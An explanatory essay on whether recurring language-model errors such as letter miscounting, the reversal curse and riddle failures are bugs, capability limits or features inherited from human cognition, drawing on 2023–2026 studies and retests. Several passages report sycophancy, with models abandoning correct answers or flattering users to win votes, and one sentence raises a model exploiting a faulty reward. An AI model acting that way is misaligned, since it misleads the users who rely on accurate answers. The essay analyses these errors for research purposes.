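# Why AI errors persist: bugs, limits of capability, or features inherited from human cognition

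## What does it mean to call an AI error a bug, a limit or an inherited feature?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by patterns it learned from an enormous body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. The models have improved very quickly, and many of the mistakes that made earlier ones notorious have gone, but others keep coming back. There are three broad explanations for these recurring errors. They may be bugs that somebody could repair, limits on what the models can compute or have learned, or features inherited from human thinking along with its strengths.

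The models of late 2026 make the puzzle plain. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the AI company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, list other feats of the same order, among them AI-assisted and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. They then tested 18 models on elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single attempt. When a model had to succeed on repeated attempts and on closely related versions of a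 question, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%. (The team kept only starting questions that had already tripped up at least one model in a panel of five, so these are known weak spots and not a sample of ordinary use.)

Models also still make false claims. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions, but some presented outdated facts as current.

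Some models give way to a user who is wrong. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes three ways of adding a user's mistaken opinion to a problem. The most damaging one cut average accuracy by 34% relative to the same problem without the opinion, and a model's reasoning ability only weakly predicted how well it resisted. In mathematics, models have recently begun to differ. *BrokenMath* (2025) found that even the best models of the time commonly tried to prove false theorems that a user gave them. Less than a year later, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked newer models to prove statements that recent research had refuted. On the August 2026 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in the comparison, sometimes did. An explanation therefore has to account for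 errors that disappear from one model but persist in another from the same year.

### How developers make a model, and where errors get in

Developers first cut a vast collection of text into *tokens*, fragments that are often a few letters long, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the token that came next. The result is a *base model*, which has learned only to predict text. Errors can enter at this stage in several ways. The text contains people's misconceptions, stereotypes and bad arguments. Tokens can also hide information, since a model that receives the word "strawberry" as two or three chunks has no direct access to its letters. Prediction runs in one direction, and a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to produce "B is A", a failure that researchers call the reversal curse. In most current models, each token can draw only on the tokens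 before it. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), cites work showing that this design alone makes a model prone to give too much weight to the order of information, whatever text it was trained on.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of instructions followed well, then have people compare answers and push the model towards the kind they prefer. The model also picks up whatever these raters like for bad reasons. Song and colleagues count this as one of three root causes of biased judgement in models, since the raters are biased themselves. Sycophancy, or putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy, is the error most often suspected of arising this way.

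Many recent systems are trained further to become *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The training rule can be very simple. In *Euston*, Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) had a small model attempt each problem eight times. An attempt scored 1 point if its final verdict matched the correct one and 0 otherwise, and training strengthened the attempts that scored above their group's average. Such a rule leaves little room for flattery, but it can still teach the wrong lesson if the problems are badly chosen. Cheng and colleagues argue that a model which has practised only on sound problems learns that it is rewarded only when it gives an answer, so it supplies a fluent derivation even for a false theorem.

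Errors can also arise after training, from how people run and grade a model. Dekoninck and colleagues found that prompts, tool limits and failed connections could change measured scores substantially. The starting model in the *Euston* experiment scored 29.5% on a true-or-false test, below the 50% expected from guessing, mainly because it reached its text limit on 38% of the items without giving a verdict. When it did give a verdict, it was right 47.6% of the time, which is close to chance.

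*Scaling* means increasing the size of the model, the amount of training data, or the computing power used for training or for each answer. Most of the field's improvement has come with some form of scaling, so it matters which errors scaling reduces.

### The three explanations

A *bug* is an error with a specific, removable cause in the data, input encoding, training objective, grading or interface that can be fixed without reducing the model's general ability. Miscounting the letters in a word is a fair example. Song and colleagues cite several studies that trace this error to the way text is encoded into tokens, among other causes. If a different encoding corrects the count and the model gets no worse at anything else, the error was a bug.

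A *capability limit* is an error that arises because the system, with the resources it is given, cannot compute or has not learned what the task requires. For example, models that multiply without a calculator soon fail as the numbers get longer. Whether an error counts as a capability limit depends on those resources, because the same model may have no trouble with a calculator or with room to write out the long multiplication.

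An *inherited feature* is an error pattern that a model acquired from human text or human approval and that comes from the same learned processes as its good answers. For example, more people choose an operation when told that 90% of patients survive than when told that 10% die. Models can also give different answers to logically equivalent wordings. Sensitivity to wording is mostly useful, since a speaker's choice of words usually carries information, but it causes errors when the wordings are equivalent.

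A fourth possibility is *convergence*, in which humans and models make the same error because they face the same problem under similar constraints, without one copying the other. A resemblance between a model's mistake and a person's is therefore not by itself evidence of inheritance.

### Origin, removal and cost

People arguing about AI errors often conflate where an error came from, whether anyone can remove it, and whether removing it makes the AI worse at other tasks. The *Euston* experiment makes it possible to examine each question separately.

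Cheng and colleagues attribute the error to the habit of rewarding answers. To remove it, they trained their model on 3,026 pairs of mathematical statements, one true and one subtly corrupted. Their main measure was the share of false statements that the model called false, minus the share of true statements that it called false, so a model could not improve just by calling all statements false more often. The figure rose from about zero to 27.5 percentage points. Surprisingly, the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition of 30 problems, fell only from 69.2% to 65.0%, a change within the range of chance, while an earlier run of the same method with less training data reduced the error less and its score fell to 40.0%.

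So the same error, with the same presumed origin, met the definition of a bug under one repair but not under another. Even the better repair did some damage. The retrained model rejected 51.5% of true statements, up from 38.5%, and accuracy on the competition answers that each model finished fell from 89.5% to 71.3%. Part of that drop arises because the original model finished mostly the easier problems, but Cheng and colleagues accept that some of it is real. These results come from one small model and a couple of training runs, so it would be rash to assume that other repairs would do similar damage. They do suggest that whether a repair "leaves general ability intact" should be measured, in more than one way, and that a failed repair shows less about an error than it seems to.

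The explanations can overlap if we separate where an error came from, whether it can be removed, and what removing it would take. An inherited pattern, for example, may be easy to remove. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) re-ran 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. One finding, that models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, had largely disappeared in the newer models. They plausibly learned this habit from human approval. Nobody has published what removing it took, but the models became much more capable over the same period, so the change cannot have severely damaged their overall ability.

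A bad training objective is a bug that no amount of scale repairs. The reversal curse is close to a pure example. Song and colleagues report that it does not affect BERT, an older model that learned to fill in gaps using the words on both sides, which suggests that one-directional prediction is the cause. They also cite an argument that scaling alone cannot cure it, because word frequency falls off so steeply that a larger collection of text keeps bringing in rare facts, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction. Training on reversed copies of the sentences helps. The reversal curse could equally be called a capability limit, since the model has not learned what the task requires. Both descriptions are correct, but calling it a bug adds that there is a specific thing to fix.

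### When an error counts as persistent

An error is *persistent* if it appears under fresh wording in successive generations of models. A single old prompt is weak evidence either way. A model may still fail it only because of its particular wording, or now pass it because the answer has entered the training data. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, cites sharp drops in the scores of DeepSeek's models and GPT-4o on programming problems newer than the models or their training data.

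Much of the published research cannot meet this standard because it is about old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models, and the median model was 15.6 months old at publication. Kelley, in *Study*, a University of Arizona news release from September 2026, quotes the physician Marvin Slepian as saying that after three years "there's still the same unfixed characteristics." His team had tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of similar age. The results may be sound for those models, but they provide little evidence about their successors.

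Queen and Zou come closer to a proper test. They call a finding expired when the trend across newer models shows a fifth or less of the originally published effect. By that rule, 44% of the findings had expired by September 2026, while 16% persisted and 6% had grown stronger. But they reused the original set-ups, so their test covers successive generations of models better than it covers new wording. Kelly and colleagues used four related versions of every question, but tested only models from a single period.

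The *error rate* is the share of answers that are wrong, while *error composition* is the mix of kinds of mistake among those wrong answers. In the exam by Kelly and colleagues, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. That figure describes composition, and the error rate could still be very low. Suppose an older model makes 100 mistakes on a test, 20 of them fallacies that people also commit, and a newer model makes 10 mistakes, 8 of them such fallacies. The humanlike share has risen from 20% to 80%, even though the number of these fallacies has fallen from 20 to 8.

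### A classification that cuts across the three explanations

Song and colleagues sort reasoning failures differently. *Fundamental* failures are intrinsic to the models' architecture or training and appear across many tasks. *Application-specific* limitations appear in particular domains where people expect competence. *Robustness* issues occur when performance looks adequate but drops after a minor change, such as reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. These categories may overlap, since Song and colleagues call cognitive biases fundamental but add that they show up as robustness problems. The table lists their label for each failure next to the explanation that seems to fit it best.

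| Failure | Label in Song and colleagues | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| "A is B" does not yield "B is A" | Fundamental | Bug in the training objective |
| Miscounting letters | Fundamental | Bug in the input encoding, at least in part |
| Long multiplication without tools | Fundamental | Capability limit |
| Different answers to equivalent wordings | Fundamental, surfacing as robustness | Inherited feature, possibly convergence |
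| Misjudging what another person believes | Application-specific | Capability limit, though the cause is unsettled |
| Failing a word problem after a change of names or numbers | Robustness | Bug if the model memorized public test questions, otherwise a limit |

The label "fundamental" is applied to errors with all three explanations, so it describes how widely a failure spreads but not whether anyone can fix it. Song and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that robust counting remained out of reach for current models and that the remedy probably lay in new architectures. By September, the letter-counting failure had disappeared on Queen and Zou's measure. The newer models may just spell the word out before they count, which would remove the error even though the encoding is as awkward as before.

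## What evidence would each explanation need?

Newer models may have come to count letters correctly by spelling words out, but developers may instead have improved the encoding, or the test words may have been in the training data. The correct count would look the same in each case. To tell a bug from a capability limit or an inherited feature, researchers need observations that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

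### What each explanation predicts

Scaling should do little to fix a bug directly, since a larger model with the same encoding or training objective has the same cause of error. Errors from a capability limit should become less common as the model gets more of whatever it lacks. An inherited feature should persist, and may grow as the model learns to imitate human writing more closely, although a good enough model could also learn from that writing that the pattern is a mistake. In *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), larger models failed less often to produce an answer, but the mix of their remaining failures did not change in a consistent direction. Across 14 models and two languages, a model that failed to produce an answer could still pick it out of four options more often than not. This suggests the model had learned the answer, which counts against missing knowledge as the cause of the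 failure.

Repairs are more informative. In *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) added spelling information to the numbers that represent each token. They trained models with and without the change on the same text in the same order, so only the encoding differed. In their largest model, which is tiny by current standards, accuracy at counting a given letter in a word rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and most general benchmarks improved slightly. We would expect this kind of improvement if a bug caused the errors. But the repaired model still got most counts wrong, and neither version spelled any of 100 words backwards correctly. Rabe and colleagues think reversal requires a step-by-step procedure as well as access to the letters, which would make this failure a capability limit.

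A repair that removes the real cause of an error should also work on new questions where the same cause would produce errors. Success on the original task doesn't guarantee this. *After the Fix* (2026) tested AI agents that were given the record of an earlier task, either the failed attempt or a corrected version. In one environment, agents with the full corrected record completed 67 of 100 new tasks, compared with 42 for agents with no record and 23 for agents with the failed one. In another environment, the figures were 41 with the corrected record, 44 with no record and 42 with the failed one, so the correction had no benefit beyond the task it came from.

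A fix that works in one model may also fail in another because the same mistake has different causes in each. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) examines seven chat models that were asked to count the items in a list. Their wrong answers formed distinct patterns, and an internal adjustment that modestly helped a Qwen model did almost nothing for a Gemma model. When the models answered wrongly, a simple statistical readout of their internal activity could usually recover the true count, so they seem to have computed the number but failed to output it.

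Comparing a base model with its post-trained version can show when an error appears. An error inherited from text should already be present in the base model, while one inherited from human approval should appear or grow during post-training. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) asks developers to give researchers copies of models from successive training stages for this comparison. But a base model only continues text and may not answer the question at all, so post-training may reveal an error that was already there.

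An inherited feature should also match human errors in direction and in the items that trigger them. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, scored how far an irrelevant cue shifted a model's answer, with positive scores for shifts in the direction psychologists expect of people and negative scores for shifts the other way. Across seven models, anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, averaged +0.16 on a scale from −1 to +1. Framing, the effect of wording the same question differently, averaged −0.34, so a score that ignored direction would have made it look more humanlike than anchoring.

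Checking whether models and people fail on the same items is a stricter test. According to *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models from several families kept missing words such as "data", "papa" and "ammo" in spelling puzzles, although people found these words easy. Human difficulty left 60% to 80% of the variation in the models' performance unexplained.

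The table lists each explanation's predictions, including what a model should lose when the error is removed. These predictions are only tendencies. The last row is the least reliable, because newer models mostly stopped giving in to users' mistaken objections without any severe loss of ability.

| Observation | Bug | Capability limit | Inherited feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend with scale | Persists while its cause remains, unless the model finds a way around it | Shrinks as the missing resource grows | Persists or grows, unless the model learns to recognize the mistake |
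| Targeted repair | Clear improvement once the specific cause is gone | Little improvement without more of the missing resource | Partial improvement |
| Transfer to new variants | Wherever the same cause operates | As far as the added resource reaches | Patchy, with the error returning in unfamiliar settings |
| Base and post-trained models | Starts at the stage that contains the defect | Usually present in both | In both if it came from text; new or stronger after post-training if it came from approval |
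| Match with human errors | Only by coincidence | Possible where people face the same limit | Same direction and same trigger items |
| Cost of removal | None, or a slight gain in ability | Extra training, computing power or tools | Some loss of related good answers |

### Why "larger models still do it" settles little

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that most of the social biases they review have persisted in later models and often worsened. Many discussions of AI errors rely on similar observations, but all three explanations predict persistence. A bug persists if nobody removes its cause, and a capability limit persists if the model has grown too little or in the wrong respect. An inherited feature persists because the next model learns from much the same text.

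If an error gets worse as models grow, that is some evidence against a capability limit, which should ease with scale. It does not show whether the error is a bug or an inherited feature. A bug could also worsen, because a stronger model trained on a faulty reward may become better at exploiting the fault. Newer models also differ from older ones in data and post-training, so a trend across generations does not isolate the effect of scale.

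Bayes' rule shows that an error's persistence should change our beliefs about its cause only a little. We multiply the starting probability of each explanation by the chance that the error would persist if that explanation were true, then rescale the three results to add up to 100%. The numbers below are illustrative, and we assume that the error has exactly one of the three causes.

| Illustrative step | Bug | Capability limit | Inherited feature |
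|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that a larger model still makes the error | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Probability after seeing that it does | 33% | 29% | 38% |
| Chance that a new encoding removes the error on fresh questions, at no cost | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Probability after seeing that too | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The first observation barely changes how likely each explanation is. The second makes a bug by far the most likely explanation, because it had an even chance of occurring if the error was a bug and a much lower chance under the other two explanations.

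Seeing the same error in many larger models does little to distinguish an inherited feature from a capability limit when the models share most of their training text and much of their design. Ten such models are closer to one observation than to ten. If they were independent, all ten making the error would raise the odds of an inherited feature over a capability limit about twelvefold.

The strong result is also weaker evidence of a bug if the "fresh" questions may have leaked into the training data. If there is an even chance that they did, and a leak would produce the same apparent success 90% of the time whatever the cause of the error, the final probability of a bug drops from 76% to 42%.

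### What can distort the evidence

Leaked questions can create errors as well as hide them. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 popular riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, with extended reasoning switched off, solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions, while 100 people solved 50.5% and 80.5%. When a model had memorized a riddle, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar drop on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Asking for structured reasoning reduced the drop but did not eliminate it.

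Rewording a test only partly guards against memorised answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) distinguishes word-for-word memory, which paraphrasing can counter, from a more diffuse kind that only new material can reveal. Psychological tests are especially vulnerable because so much has been written about them. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), models recalled items from well-known questionnaires, understood the scoring and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that familiarity affects people's results too, so a fair comparison needs questions that are new to both people and models.

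Developers may also patch a famous failure without fixing its cause. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues wrote that many models had improved on the "strawberry" question, but that recent models still failed on small variants of it. Training on the question could produce this pattern, though the pattern does not prove that anyone did so deliberately. For *Hubble* (2025), researchers deliberately put test questions into the training data. One of the tests uses pairs of sentences that differ slightly and have different answers, and training on one sentence did not improve models' performance on the other. On the original test, a patch of this kind would look the same as a repaired bug, so the repair has to be tested on variants that its developers never saw.

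Prompts and settings matter because a model may have an ability that a particular test fails to bring out. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes an experiment by Hu and Frank on grammar. Models often did worse when researchers asked them which of two sentences was better English than when researchers checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. Answering the explicit question required an extra skill unrelated to grammar.

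Settings can also mislead because a model may not follow them. Kraishan requested thinking budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, but GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens on average at all three. DeepSeek-R1 averaged more than 1,000 even with a requested budget of zero. Anyone who recorded only the requested budgets might have concluded that extra reasoning made no difference to GPT-5.1, when the model had done no extra reasoning.

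Comparisons between models and people are misleading if the people get more help. Millière and Rathkopf recount a study in which humans beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects across nested clauses, but only the humans had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, gave models a few examples first, they did as well as the humans or better. Researchers can also equalize conditions by giving people less help. For *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), each participant answered a single test question before any screening questions, so that nobody could learn from practice.

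Some claims about humanlike behaviour are made without testing any people. Kraishan's experiment, for example, took the expected direction of human bias from the benchmark's coding. That may be safe for a bias as well studied as anchoring, but answer keys can be poor guides to what people do. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) had 117 people answer questions from nine AI benchmarks, and on average their responses matched the official answers only 69.7% of the time. A model that departs from the key may therefore be giving the answer most people would give.

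A measure of capability can depend on human approval. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, found that a larger share of more capable models' wrong answers matched known human fallacies. Their main measure of capability was a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. If voters prefer answers whose reasoning resembles their own, humanlike errors could raise a model's rating and so produce part of the correlation.

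*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site of the same type, warns that such rankings do not directly measure accuracy. Presentation clearly affects votes, although the evidence on length conflicts. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, whereas *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) concludes that Arena voters favour brevity, fluency and apparent confidence. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to return to the models that gave them. A model could therefore gain votes through sycophancy, which is one of the errors under study.

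Still, Arena ratings are informative. *From Benchmarks to Skills* reports a correlation of 0.73 between them and average skill scores derived from benchmarks. Richardson and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the ratings with estimates of training compute, which voters cannot influence, but they had estimates for only 19 of their 38 models.

### Why resemblance does not establish inheritance

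An error that passes all these checks, and that models make in the same direction and on the same questions as people, could still be a case of convergence. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small model on a million computer-generated equations and no human prose. The equations multiplied payoffs by probabilities and combined the results, as a perfectly rational gambler would. They then used the model's internal representations to predict how people choose between gambles. These representations accounted for 70.8% of the variation in a large set of human choices, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory, a leading psychological account of how people treat risk, and 21.0% for the same model before training. The trained model's representations also weighted losses more heavily than equal gains,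 as people tend to do.

This is good evidence that a humanlike pattern can arise without human prose, but it has two limits. First, the researchers fitted their predictions to human choices, so the result is about what information the model contained and does not show that the model would gamble as people do. Second, the humanlike distortions were clearest when the numbers in the equations followed real-world frequencies, which the researchers modelled on English phrases about probability and on payments from British bank accounts. Although the model never saw a human decision, it learned from numbers with the same statistics as the ones people meet in daily life.

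An AI error can also be inherited from humans without resembling a human error. The models in the riddle experiment had learned human riddles, but they erred in the opposite direction from humans. Comparing AI and human errors is therefore a good way to find errors that may be inherited, but confirming that they are takes an experiment that changes the suspected source and holds everything else fixed.

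To test whether an error comes from a pattern in the training text, researchers would train two otherwise identical models from scratch, one of them on text without that pattern. If the error disappears with the pattern, it came from the text. If it remains, convergence or the model's design becomes a more likely cause. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call retraining on different text costly and unrealistic, but it is feasible with very small models. When Zhu and colleagues removed the answers from their equations and scrambled the plus and minus signs, the variation they could explain fell from 70.8% to 61.4% on one set of gambles and from 65.5% to 33.8% on another. The resemblance evidently depended more on correct arithmetic for the second set.

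Researchers can test when an error arose by swapping post-training data between two base models. The error arose in post-training if it moves with the data, and earlier if it stays with the base model. Itzhak and colleagues ran this experiment and found that the pattern of biases mostly stayed with the base model. Their two main base models differed in architecture as well as training text, so the experiment shows roughly when the biases arose but doesn't show that human writing caused them.

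The most direct way to test whether human approval causes an error is to change only the reward. Two copies of one base model would train on the same questions for the same length of time, one rewarded when users like its answers and the other when its answers are correct. If only the first copy became sycophantic, approval would be the cause. The finding that people prefer flattering answers makes this outcome plausible, but it cannot show that this preference caused any particular model to flatter its users.

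## Which reported failures have been repaired, and which have lasted?

Few experiments change one suspected cause and hold everything else fixed. Rougher evidence is much more common. Researchers have documented many language model errors since late 2022, and anyone can ask newer models the same questions to see which errors remain.

Much of that list describes old models. Among the publications that *When Technology Outruns Science* tracks, 16% of those from 2023 evaluated a model at least a year old. By 2026 the share was 69%, and a quarter of that year's publications evaluated models that were nearly three years old or older. In a commentary on Queen and Zou, Stephen Turner gives an example from the journal *PLOS One*. An article of April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions, but its authors had tested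 only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. (They acknowledged this limitation themselves.)

Discounting such results by a fixed amount for their age would not correct them. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that a newer model may barely change the score on a task its predecessor had nearly mastered, yet cross a practical threshold in programming. Findings about how people and institutions use AI may stay informative for longer. Researchers can learn whether a particular failure persists only by testing for it again.

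### Fifty findings, twenty newer models

The broadest retest so far is by Queen and Zou of Stanford University, who tested 20 models, small and large, from eight developers. For each of the 50 findings, they fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then divided the trend's value on 30 September 2026 by the effect in the original paper. A ratio of 1 means the effect is as strong as first reported, and 0 means it has gone. A finding expires once the trend falls to a fifth of the original effect. For example, if a paper reported that a distraction lowered models' accuracy by 50 percentage points, the finding would expire once the trend fell to 10 points.

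| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in other number bases; missing facts in the middle of a long text; abandoning a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse; questions that require linking two facts; instructions spread over several turns; some social biases |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgement |
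| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models that act as judges favouring their own output; praise that follows the user's preference; uneven "random" numbers |

Queen and Zou conclude that most of the findings had expired or substantially weakened within 15 months of publication. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a report on the study for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) writes that the findings lasted about 16 months on average. The shortest-lived finding he mentions, that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic, expired after about six weeks. Models' tendency to stereotype Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

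The 16-month average covers only the findings that expired, and the other 28 had not expired when the study ended. If those 28 lasted two years on average, the average for all 50 would be about 20 months, and if they lasted three years, it would be about 27 months. According to a caption in Gubailovsky's article, about 60% of failures were still visible two years after publication, which is compatible with a short average lifetime among the findings that did expire.

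Only one form of sycophancy grew stronger, although Gubailovsky also lists sycophancy among the failures that did. Newer models are more inclined to praise what the user already likes, but much less inclined to abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception expired. A developer can check whether a model kept a correct answer, but has no correct answer to check against when a model praises a user's poem.

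Retesting cannot always establish that the original failure was real. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes how researchers re-examined their own claim that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were "structurally" inaccessible. Their evidence could not distinguish a fault in the model from a timeout, a provider's error or a fault in the testing software, and five runs with one of Zhipu's models had succeeded. The companies had since retired the models, so nobody could repeat the original test. If faulty testing software caused a published failure, the failure will seem to have been repaired when a later model is tested with working software.

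### How models came to count letters

One of OpenAI's tokenizers splits the word "strawberry", on its own, into the fragments "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces each with a number. The model receives these numbers instead of the letters. To count the r's, it must have learned that the fragments contain one, none and two, and then add them up. Ordinary prose seldom mentions how a fragment is spelled, so the model has to learn this from indirect evidence such as spelling lists and typing errors. If it answers immediately, it must also recall and add the counts before it writes its first word.

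Developers have a good reason to keep this encoding, because splitting text into single letters would make every document several times longer for the model and take more computation to process. Newer models could have come to give the right count in at least three ways, which should lead to different behavior on new questions.

| Possible change | Invented words | Answering at once, with no written steps | Other spelling tasks |
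|---|---|---|---|
| The encoding now carries spelling information | Correct | Correct | Better wherever hidden letters were the obstacle |
| The model spells the word out, then counts | Correct | Often wrong | Better if the task can proceed letter by letter |
| The model memorized the answer | Often wrong | Correct for famous words only | No better |

Rabe and colleagues tried the first change in their small models, where it roughly doubled accuracy but left most counts wrong. The second is the most likely explanation for the improvement in today's large models. When a model writes "s, t, r, a, w" with the letters separated, each letter usually becomes a separate token, which the model can tell apart from the others and count. Reasoning models already write out intermediate steps, so they may have learned this method without any developer working specifically on letter counting. Memorization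 surely helps too, because the strawberry question became so famous that its answer appears all over the web.

Queen and Zou's verdict of "expired" fits any of the three. There is less evidence about generalization. Rabe and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that recent models still failed on small variants of the strawberry question. In August, The AI Downside's *‘It Invented the Feathers’* (2026) collected complaints from users of the programmers' forum Hacker News, including some about miscounted letters. These are anecdotes, with no record of how often the same models counted correctly. But they are consistent with the Stanford result, since a finding can expire on the overall trend while particular models still make the error often.

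If spelling words out fixed the letter counting, it should work for any word a user can type. It should also stop working when the user forbids the model to write out its steps, because the model still encodes words the same way.

### Why the reversal curse has only weakened

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer." Training adjusts the model so that each token becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Training on this sentence therefore makes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" more probable after "Tom Cruise's mother is". It does not similarly raise the probability of "Tom Cruise" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is", because the model predicts the son's name before the mother's name has appeared. The two sentences state the same fact, but the model's probability for the mother's name given the son's is separate from its probability for the son's name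 given the mother's.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), who named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Questions about obscure parents might be harder, so the researchers also trained models on statements about invented people. Models trained only on statements that put the name before the description could almost never produce the name from the description. Yet models could reverse a statement placed in the prompt, so they could make the inference but could not retrieve the stored fact in the reverse direction.

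Training on reversed copies of sentences addresses this cause directly. The copies have to keep names intact, or the model learns strings of words that nobody will ask for. They also add a lot of text to process. This training should help with every fact that appears in both orders, but a fact the model later learns in only one order would still be hard to retrieve in the other.

A model may also pass the famous test without such training. Many articles about the reversal curse mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer and her son in both orders, so the missing sentence is now available for this pair. A reasoning model can instead propose several possible sons and check the mother of each.

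That second method may explain why the reversal curse has only weakened while letter-counting errors have disappeared. Both errors have a specific cause in how developers build models, and a model can sometimes work around it. When a model counts letters, the word is already in the prompt, so the model can spell it out. To reverse a fact, the model has to find a name that isn't in the prompt, and checking candidates helps only if the right name is among them.

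### Does passing a famous test mean anything?

In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala collects failures by models of early 2025 and earlier, and argues that later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of progress towards general intelligence. He thinks developers could easily train a model to do any one of the tasks. He is worried that the models had not picked up such simple skills from everything else they had learned. Training on the published examples would correct those failures without fixing that weakness.

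One of Sotala's examples is a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a board of nine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared, and it failed to correct this properly when Sotala pointed out the faulty move. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 each made at least one illegal diagonal move. GPT-4.5 gave 30 moves as the length of the shortest solution, although a solver found one with 15. But when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it described a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran code that found the 15-move solution. Claude was able to solve the puzzle, but only did so when the conversation led up to it.

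Other examples came from writing. In one story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, but Claude later had her touch the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. Some models kept asking several questions at once when told to ask one at a time.

Developers have reasons to fix what people complain about. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist quoted in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), describes AI companies as "producing models that respond to observed problems." His description doesn't establish that they train on the published examples. A company might respond to a complaint about letter counting by adding the "strawberry" example to its training data, or by teaching the model to spell words out before counting.

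Sotala's claim that success would provide "zero evidence" is too strong, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely a narrow patch is. Suppose that a model without the underlying weakness passes a test 95% of the time, while a model that still has it passes only if somebody trained it on that test. If the chance of such training is 80%, a pass multiplies the odds that the weakness is gone by only about 1.2, but if the chance is 10%, it multiplies them by 9.5. The 80% figure might suit the strawberry question, while 10% seems closer for a homemade sliding puzzle in a blog post.

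There is also probably no single underlying weakness to look for. Sotala suggests several, including reliance on stereotyped patterns, failure to choose the right method and poor spatial reasoning. A model could overcome one of these and still have the others. The open physics problems that Anthropic's models solved in 2026 are strong evidence against his broader doubt that such systems can handle novelty, since no training set contained the solutions. But solving those problems does not show that the same models will keep track of an everyday object such as a jacket.

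### What fresh variants would have to show

A tester could tell a patch from a repair by comparing an older model and a newer one on both the publicized question and new questions of the same difficulty. The illustrative figures below show the two outcomes.

| Model | Publicized question | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% correct | 20% correct |
| Newer model after a narrow patch | 95% correct | 25% correct |
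| Newer model after a general repair | 95% correct | 93% correct |

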